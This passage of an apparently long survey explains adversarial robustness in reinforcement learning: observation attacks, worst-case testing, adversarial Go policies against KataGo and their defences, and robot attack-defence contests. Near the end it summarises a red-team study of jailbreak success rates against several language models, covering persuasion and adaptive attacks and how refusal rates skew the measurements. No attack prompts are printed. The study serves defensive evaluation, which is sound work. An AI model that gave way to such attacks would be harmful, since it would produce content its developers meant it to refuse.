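| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first policy earns the full 100 from every state without an adversary, but earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always display a state that prompts the wrong action. The same happens to every deterministic policy that uses both actions. The other four policies in the table ignore their observations, so the adversary can't affect them.

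To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, an agent must always stay there. It must also stay when it sees state 1, because otherwise the adversary would display state 1 in the other two states and make it move. But an agent that stays whatever it sees earns nothing from state 1, where an agent that decides by coin toss earns 50. So no policy in this class is best from all three states. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still sensibly look for the policy with the highest average. An agent that starts in state 1, for instance, does best by moving about one time in ten.

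An agent with memory can withstand the adversary if it can see its rewards. It first stays once, whatever observation it is shown. If the reward is 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If the reward is 0, it is in state 1 and should move once, then stay from then on. Its total reward is 99, 100 and 100 when it starts in states 1, 2 and 3, and the adversary cannot lower these totals. Zhang and colleagues leave policies with memory to later work.

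### Penalising changes of action

Since false observations do damage only by changing what the agent does, Zhang and colleagues can bound that damage. For a policy without memory, the largest loss of return that an attack can cause is at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a single reward and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance is 1 for an agent that follows the sign and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

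The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it multiplies the change in action probabilities by about 20,000, while the return can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a false observation changes those probabilities by less than about 0.005. Its main use was to suggest a training method. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches for the permitted false observation that changes the agent's behaviour the most, and adds a penalty for the size of that change.

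The penalty suits problems where similar observations require similar actions. For example, a walking robot should move its legs in much the same way when a joint sensor is slightly off. At the doors, the two readings of the sign require opposite actions, so the penalty could only push the agent towards ignoring the sign.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. The table shows average returns without an attack before the slash, and under the most damaging of five attacks after it.

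| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, with attacks on half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO with the penalty | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Simply attacking the agent during training, the usual remedy in image classification, ruined its ordinary performance. The penalty improved returns under attack on all three robots and did not lower returns without an attack. On Humanoid, it raised the return without an attack by about a quarter, so making an agent robust doesn't always worsen its ordinary performance.

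In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. For one version of the method, Zhang and colleagues also proved that no change within this limit would have altered any of the agent's actions in the test games. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, they could prove this for slightly under half of the actions.

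A score under attack only shows how the agent does against the attacks tested. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains the agent and an attacker in turn, so the agent practises against an opponent that has learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues tested agents trained this way on a four-legged robot called Ant. The agents averaged 3,765 under that kind of learned attack, but only 220 under a newer attack with the same budget.

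### Adding false observations to the task class

If the adversary must decide before play whether to turn the sign, adding the two tasks with false signs to the class makes uniform performance and robustness equivalent again. But the guarantee is of little use if even the best agent has a worst-case regret of 1/2.

The agent can have much smaller regret if it can detect the alteration. If a turned sign shows its unpainted back, for example, an agent that follows painted signs and does the opposite of unpainted ones has zero regret on all four tasks. An agent can also detect the alteration from its results. Suppose it plays 100 rounds, with the prize placed at random each time, and the sign is either always true or always false. The agent can follow the sign in the first round and, if the room is empty, do the opposite from then on, so it loses at most one prize. An adversary can prevent this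 by deciding in every round whether to turn the sign, because the agent then can't use earlier results to tell whether the current sign is true.

The agent can also do well if it doesn't need the altered information. If it can hear which room holds the prize and is right 95% of the time, it can ignore the sign and have a regret of 0.05 on all four tasks. The agent that used its rewards to work out where it was on the ring did something similar.

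When neither condition holds, no amount of practice with false signs will help, because training cannot supply information that the adversary has removed.

### What supervised learning means by robustness

Researchers have debated the link between robustness and generalisation for longer in supervised learning, where a system learns to predict labels from examples. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from using different definitions.

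In *Robustness and Generalization* (2012), Huan Xu and Shie Mannor call a learning algorithm robust if one can divide all possible examples into finitely many groups, such that the loss on a new example is close to the loss on any training example in the same group. They prove that a weak form of this property is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. In their definition, the new examples come from the same source as the training data, and no adversary alters them.

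Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish two definitions that do include an adversary. Let $c(x)$ be the correct label of input $x$, let $h(x)$ be the prediction, and let $B_\rho(x)$ contain every input that the adversary can produce by changing at most $\rho$ bits of $x$. The two risks are

$$P\big(\exists z \in B_\rho(x):\ h(z) \neq c(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(\exists z \in B_\rho(x):\ h(z) \neq c(z)\big).$$

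The first definition, called "constant in the ball", compares the prediction with $c(x)$, the correct answer for the original input, even after the adversary changes that input. The second, called "exact in the ball", compares it with $c(z)$, the correct answer for the changed input. Suppose the input is the sign, and the adversary can reverse it with one change. An agent that follows the sign has a risk of 1 under the first definition, because the prize has not moved. Its risk is 0 under the second, because the reversed sign counts as a truthful sign for the other task. Attacks on an agent's observations fit the first definition, since the true state stays the same.

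Under the first definition, even a perfect predictor can fail. Gourdeau and colleagues mention parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of those bits changes the label, so the correct function has a risk of 1.

This is also the kind of robustness that can conflict with accuracy, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) notes, citing Tsipras and colleagues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) considers a prediction problem with one feature that is right with probability $p$ and that the adversary cannot reverse. Many other features are each only weakly informative. Together they allow almost perfect predictions, but the adversary can reverse their evidence by changing each of them slightly. The paper proves that a predictor with an accuracy of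 at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ under attack. With $p = 0.95$, a predictor that is normally right 99% of the time is right at most 19% of the time under attack, whereas one that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. More data does not remove this conflict, because the fragile features are informative as long as nobody tampers with them.

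Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues describe a conflict with a different cause in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). In their problem, a learner with unlimited data would find a predictor that is both accurate and robust. With a small sample, however, training the learner to answer correctly on altered copies of the training examples can make it less accurate on other inputs. They report that adding unlabelled data removes most of the conflict. So a drop in accuracy after adversarial training does not by itself show that the task makes accuracy and robustness incompatible.

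### When the data cannot show what the adversary will exploit

Under the second definition, a perfect predictor cannot fail, but the learner has to be right about inputs it may never have seen. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even if the adversary can change only one bit.

In their simplest example, the label is either the first or the second bit of the input, and the two bits are always equal in the natural data. Ordinary learning is trivial because either rule predicts every natural example correctly. But if an adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree. Any prediction the learner then makes is wrong under one of the rules, and it can't tell from any amount of natural data which rule is correct. Its risk is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of them. The mouse in the cheese mazes has the same problem if the cheese is always in the corner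 during training.

Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every class of labelling rules except trivial ones, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input. For any other class, some distribution of data prevents a learner from becoming robust with a number of examples that grows polynomially with the size of the input, even if the learner has unlimited computing power.

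Robust learning can also be hard under a less contrived distribution. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and the label is 1 only if 40 particular bits are all 1. A random input meets this condition about once in a trillion times, so a learner practically always sees the label 0 and gets no clue about which 40 bits matter. If two such rules use different bits, then for at least half of all inputs, an adversary who can flip 20 bits can satisfy one rule without satisfying the other, and the learner cannot be right about both. Gourdeau proves that for rules of this kind, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to $2^\rho$, where $\rho$ is the number of bits the adversary can flip. For 20 flips, that is about a million, ignoring constants. A reasonable number of examples is enough if $\rho$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

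Gourdeau also shows that letting the learner ask for the labels of individual inputs near the training examples doesn't remove the exponential growth. The learner does better if it can ask whether its predictions are right throughout a region around an example, and receive a counterexample if they are not. Gourdeau gives algorithms that succeed when this region is as large as the adversary's reach, but if it is smaller, robust learning without assumptions about the distribution remains impossible for many classes of rules.

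### Adversarial training on robots

A robot's controller may be robust to small changes in its input and still work badly. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), using a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. The robot's two neural networks learned from labelled examples, not from rewards. One recognised the gestures that switch the robot on and off, and the other turned laser-scanner measurements into movements.

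Adversarial training with changes of at most one step on the 256-step colour scale left the gesture network's number of misread gestures at two over seven test scenarios. Training with changes of up to two steps, which people still can't see, raised the number to 18.

For the movement network, Lechner and colleagues used a method that guarantees the robot will never drive forwards when certain laser beams detect an object within 20 cm. They enforced three versions of the rule.

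| When the robot must not drive forwards | Accuracy on held-out data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam under 20 cm, the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule was the only one that completed every scenario, but also the only one that an attacker could trick into driving at a large object 10 cm away. With the first two versions of the rule, the robot failed only when it had to drive forwards, as in a narrow hallway. These situations are close to those where the rule forbids driving forwards. Seven scenarios on one robot are a small test, so the difference between five and four successes means little, but the fall from seven to none is harder to dismiss.

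The same group returned to the question with larger networks and newer training methods. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models on three tasks. The newer methods helped, especially in combination, but the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training was still about ten times as large as the improvement from these methods.

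In one task, models trained on images from summer and winter steered a simulated car. Each model drove 200 times in those conditions and 200 times in autumn or at night. The two models that coped best with heavy adversarial training were a network with 17 times as many parameters as the basic one and a vision transformer, which has a different design. But no adversarially trained model could handle autumn and night driving. Darkness changes an image far more than the training attacks did, so robustness to tiny changes in each pixel gave the models no general ability to deal with unfamiliar images.

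Ezgi Korkmaz found something similar for game-playing agents in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023). Agents with ordinary training withstood natural changes to the image, such as blurring and rotation, better than adversarially trained ones did.

### Changing the defence during play

A policy built for the worst attack is needlessly cautious when the attack is weak or absent. Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent switch policies between episodes based on its rewards. At the doors, it could switch between following the sign and doing the opposite. If the signs are all true or all false, it soon wins nearly every time. But if the adversary turns each sign with probability 1/2, the agent wins half the time, no better than guessing.

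Liu and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy for the attacks that actually happened. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows both more slowly than the number of episodes and only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even if the attacker can show the agent only the true state or one particular alternative. However, their proof relies on an attacker who swaps states with very different rewards and consequences. They suggest that the result may not apply when the attacker can make only small changes and similar states have similar rewards and consequences, but they leave the question open.

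Their method, PROTECTED, avoids the difficulty by preparing a small set of $K$ policies in advance. Each new policy has to do better than any mixture of the existing ones against at least some attack. During play, an algorithm for choosing among uncertain options raises the probability of the policies that have earned the most. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

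$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}} + g,$$

where $g$ is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it against the same attack. With five policies, the first term is a fifth of the highest possible return after 800 episodes, and takes about 13,000 episodes to fall to a twentieth.

A larger set of policies makes $g$ smaller but takes longer to search. In a worst-case problem that Liu and colleagues construct, with two states and two actions, getting $g$ below 1/4 requires at least $2^H$ policies, which is over a million for $H = 20$ steps.

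The simulated robots were much easier. The table compares PROTECTED, using five policies, with WocaR-PPO, an earlier method that trains a single policy for the worst case. The number before each slash is the average return without an attack, and the number after it is the average return under the strongest attack tested.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
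| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The gains under attack are large on Walker2d and Ant, but on Hopper and Halfcheetah they are smaller than the variation between episodes. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, and the agent found its best policy within 800 episodes against attackers that didn't change. On Ant, it also did better when the attack switched on and off. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods.

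PROTECTED learns only from the total reward of a completed episode, so it suits an agent that can recover from some bad episodes while it finds out what kind of attack it faces. If doors locked behind the agent, a false sign in the first episode would be enough to defeat it.

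## How can an agent with a high average score have tasks or opponents it always loses to?

An agent can fail on tasks that nobody has tampered with, or against opponents who keep to the rules, even when its observations are accurate. If such tasks and opponents are rare, they barely affect its average score, and testers may never find them.

### What random tests can show

Suppose an agent always fails on certain tasks, which have total probability $p$, and succeeds on all the others. The chance that $N$ randomly drawn tasks include none of the failing ones is $(1-p)^N$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. After $N$ tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is at most about $3/N$, which is 1% for 300 tests.

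The bound limits how often the agent fails but not how badly, so its regret on the failing tasks may be as large as the class allows. The bound also shrinks slowly as the number of tests grows. If a failing task is drawn with a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and a class may contain even rarer tasks. Random testing therefore can't establish a uniform guarantee over rare tasks.

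*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to test them for about 300 million miles without an accident.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. One agent might have a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts a task, while another always fails on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. Both score 90% on average. If testers run each task ten times, the first agent succeeds in all ten runs on about 35% of the tasks, and the second does so on 90% of them. The second agent looks more reliable by this measure, but it never succeeds on the other 10%.

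### Searching for the worst task

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Uesato and colleagues did this for two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random posture, and failed if the body fell.

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the track or posture. A typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for the network to learn from, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often. They also told the network the stage of training, so it could learn which situations were hard at every stage. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of situations at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated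 this with new batches until the agent failed.

The table shows the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing would have taken about three days to find a failure, while guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

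Uesato and colleagues also tested each agent by replaying the situations where it had failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents, which could now handle all those situations but still failed in others.

A guided search finds more failures than an ordinary sample would, so testers have to correct for this to estimate the true failure rate. Suppose winding tracks make up 1% of all tracks but half of the tests. Each failure on a winding track then counts as 0.02 of a failure. If the agent crashes in 10 of 50 tests on winding tracks and in none of 50 on other tracks, the estimated failure rate is $10 \times 0.02 / 100$, or 0.2%. An ordinary sample of 100 tracks would include about one winding track and would probably show no crashes.

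If the predictor is accurate, the estimate varies least when testers draw each situation $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$P(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is its ordinary probability and $f(x)$ is its predicted risk. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing couldn't rank 36 of them, because none of those had failed by the end of the tests.

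The predictor gives testers little help if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't. The search is also limited to situations that the ordinary distribution can produce.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that explored three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. On average, the agents reached the goal about as well as people do. The researchers then optimised the structure of the maze to make the agent do as badly as possible, and found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, where the agents failed to reach the goal. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) add that random sampling almost never produces such mazes, and that the mazes stay hard for the agent even after many walls are removed.

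The agents could get through more complicated mazes, so difficulty in the usual sense can't explain these failures. Ruderman and colleagues also found that when one agent failed on a maze, others often failed on it too, including agents with a very different network design. This suggests that the failures came from something the agents had in common, such as the mazes they trained on.

If a search finds a task the agent fails, the agent's largest regret is at least its regret on that task. Finding no failures is weak evidence that there are none, because a better search might find one. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that had looked robust against weak attacks had almost 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

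Formal verification can prove that no input in a whole region causes a failure. It calculates limits on what a network could output for those inputs and checks that every output within the limits is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues used this method to prove that tiny changes to the image would not alter an agent's actions in Pong. However, the calculated limits may be too wide to prove a property that is true, and Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are hard to apply to large networks.

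### Opponents as tasks

In a two-player game, an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the agent's environment, so each such opponent defines a task. The agent's average score depends on which opponents it usually meets.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose that 98% of opponents always play rock, 1% always play paper and 1% always play scissors. An agent that always plays paper has an average return of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but loses every game to the 1% of opponents who play scissors.

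Exploitability measures this weakness. The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $V(\pi;\sigma)$ be the agent's expected return with policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and let

$$v = \max_{\pi'}\min_{\sigma} V(\pi';\sigma)$$

be the value of the game, the highest return that any policy can guarantee. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$v - \min_{\sigma} V(\pi;\sigma),$$

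the amount by which the policy falls short of that guarantee against the opponent who is best at beating it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game have an exploitability of zero.

The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors chooses each move with probability 1/3.

| Policy | Return against rock | Return against paper | Return against scissors | Exploitability | Largest regret |
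|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper 2/3 of the time, rock and scissors 1/6 each | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play guarantees an expected return of 0 against every opponent, but its regret against a player who always plays rock is 1, because paper would win every game. No policy that must move before learning anything about its opponent can have a lower worst-case regret. Any such policy's expected returns against the three fixed opponents (always rock, always paper and always scissors) add up to 0, while the best replies would earn 3 in total, so its regret against at least one of them is 1 or more.

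A policy's exploitability never exceeds its largest regret, because the best reply to any opponent earns at least $v$, which the equilibrium policy guarantees. A policy with small regret against every opponent is therefore hard to exploit. However, a policy that is impossible to exploit can still have large regret, as equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors does when it misses easy wins. An agent that plays many rounds can look for those wins, but the lower bounds for learning against changing opponents limit how well it can do.

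Many game-playing programs learn through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learned the best reply to its previous version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would beat the one before, but none would be harder to exploit than the last. Idealised forms of self-play avoid these cycles and provably converge to an equilibrium, but practical training has no such guarantee.

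AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an early demonstration in which trained agents did well on average against normal and randomly moving opponents, but extremely badly against opponents trained specifically to beat them. Those opponents did not look challenging to a person. Finding such an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger one may exist.

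### A superhuman Go program with a weakness

The agents in that early work were simulated robots less skilled than humans, so their weaknesses might have been due to general incompetence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

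The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It can also search through possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Without search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

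Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect. The table shows how often this adversary beat the original program.

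| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but even at 10 million visits it lost most games to the adversary. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on a good home computer. The win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so it has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the adversary is well ahead even allowing for that.

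If each player is equally likely to get either colour, the value of the game is a win probability of 0.5. If an adversary wins 97% of such games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that real games contain fewer such cycles among highly skilled players, but KataGo was vulnerable to this one despite its skill.

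Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make it practically unbeatable.

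KataGo's own predictions gave little warning of these losses. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often revised that estimate only one move before its opponent captured the ring. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Three attempts to fix it

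In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that doesn't make game-losing mistakes a person would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and that can overcome its remaining weaknesses by searching more.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the simplest defence, starting a small share of training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions where the attack was under way. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary.

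For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which does not work this way. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players.

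They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | New strategy, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Next in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
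| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none met the researchers' standards. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% as much computation to train as the program it attacked, but it hardly ever won once that program searched more. The last adversary in the series took 26% as much computation to train as the defended program, and it still won 42% of games at a very high search setting.

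The nine-round program also generalised poorly. It beat all the adversaries it had trained against in earlier rounds, usually with only a modest amount of search. But it lost to new ones that used the same basic strategy with a different shape of ring or different stones inside it. To a person, these variants look much the same and are equally easy to defend against.

The result is striking because the losses are avoidable in principle. Both Go players see the whole board, so the game avoids the conflict that arises when a false sign looks exactly like a true one, and a policy with zero exploitability exists in theory. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play as a cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to discover it.

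They still think that training against a large enough range of attacks might work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. One way to reduce this computation is to search directly for situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent. Samvelyan describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for a varied collection of these situations and works with any design of agent.

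### Robots and language models under attack

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar contest in which attackers and defenders of a humanoid robot's control system repeatedly revised their programs in response to each other.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 8 | 8 |
| Defence only | 8 | 8 |
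| Attack only | 40 | 10 |
| Attack and defence | 120 | 25 |

The robot succeeded in all eight clean runs, but this only bounds its failure rate under normal conditions at about 31% with 95% confidence. Nothing in those runs indicated that most attacks would succeed. Of the 120 runs with both an attack and a defence, 90 used attacks that had disrupted the mission when there was no defence, and the robot reached the goal in 11 of these. The other 30 used attacks that had not stopped the robot when there was no defence, yet it reached the goal in only 14 of them. Some defences may therefore have made matters worse during an attack, although they caused no failures without one.

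For language models, the hostile inputs are texts meant to make a model produce something it should refuse. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often such attacks succeeded against three models from the AI company Anthropic. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, but rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, a minor update. The kind of attack that takes the least effort, a single attempt at persuasion, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1.

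The measured rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Across 50,000 attempts that disguised requests in fixed ways, the confirmed success rate was at most 0.2%, while attacks that adapted to the models' replies succeeded far more often. A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have concluded that the models were almost completely robust.

Low attack success rates can still matter if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 2.72% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 25 attempts and 94% after 100. At 8.19% per attempt, it would be 88% after 25. These figures only illustrate how quickly small risks can add up, because real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time, and others may succeed easily.

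Part of the difference in attack success between the two Fable models comes from how often they refuse. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of hostile prompts, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Across all the prompts, one adaptive attack succeeded about 1.7 times as often against Fable 5.1. Among the prompts that each model answered, the ratio was about 1.25. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test but be useless, much as an agent that acts at random has no generalisation gap but performs poorly. For the persuasion attacks, however, the difference remained among answered prompts, and the study treats it as a real loss of robustness.

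Training against an attacker can also make language models more robust. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a model trained in a game against an attacking model was significantly more robust than models with other defences against three established attack methods that adapt to their target. The advantage was largest against attacks written in readable language, which were the main target of the training. These tests are more demanding than a fixed list of prompts, but they used the attack methods' default settings. The result calls for caution, because the nine-round Go program also looked strong until somebody trained a new adversary against it.

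### Does robustness come with capability?

These failures might disappear as agents get better, since many look like plain mistakes, which more capable agents make less often. Some evidence supports this. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, and the separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81% to 4% when the program's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but doesn't make an agent fully robust by itself.

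But in the same experiments, KataGo, which was far better than any person at ordinary Go, lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary that beat the latest network was also effective against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. An adversary trained against that weaker version did badly against the later ones. Further training had therefore made KataGo stronger on average while replacing some weaknesses with others.

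How far this applies to other agents is debatable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, however, consider Go an especially favourable case for robustness, because the programs are far above human level, an adversary can only make legal moves, and the aim of the game is already to beat an opponent. If robustness is hard to achieve there, they expect it to be harder in more open-ended settings.

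Attacks on language models succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, as we would expect if robustness improved with capability, but their success rate rose again with Fable 5.1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because developers change a model's safety training and its readiness to refuse along with its abilities. The study concludes that developers should test each new version separately for each kind of harm, because a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

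An agent's training objective may matter more than how strong it becomes. Self-play rewards KataGo for beating opponents like itself, which rarely exploit a weakness that both players share. Some programs for poker and the board game Stratego instead use methods designed to approach an equilibrium, and they play at a high level. Tseng and colleagues suggest these methods, and training against a varied population of opponents, as promising alternatives for Go. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary searches for a weakness, because all the successful attacks on KataGo relied on practising against a fixed program.

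## What must an agent know about its environment to succeed on every task?

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, yet it loses to a strategy that amateurs can beat. An agent can therefore know precisely what each action does and still fail badly. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent could succeed on every task without knowing how its environment works. Model-based agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions and plan with those predictions, while model-free agents learn only which actions work well. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that reacts to it directly doesn't need an internal one.

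*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must learn how its environment works. If an agent does well on every goal in a certain large class, anyone who can query its policy can use the responses to work out the environment's transition probabilities.

### Success on every goal

In this setting, the environment stays the same and only the goal changes, so each goal is a task with the same dynamics and a different reward. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen at some point and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number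 of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy $\pi$ is deterministic and that, for every goal $g$ of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, g) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', g).$$

This uniform guarantee limits regret on every goal to a fraction $\delta$, called the failure rate, of the best achievable success rate. If the best policy achieves a goal half of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

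Let $p$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

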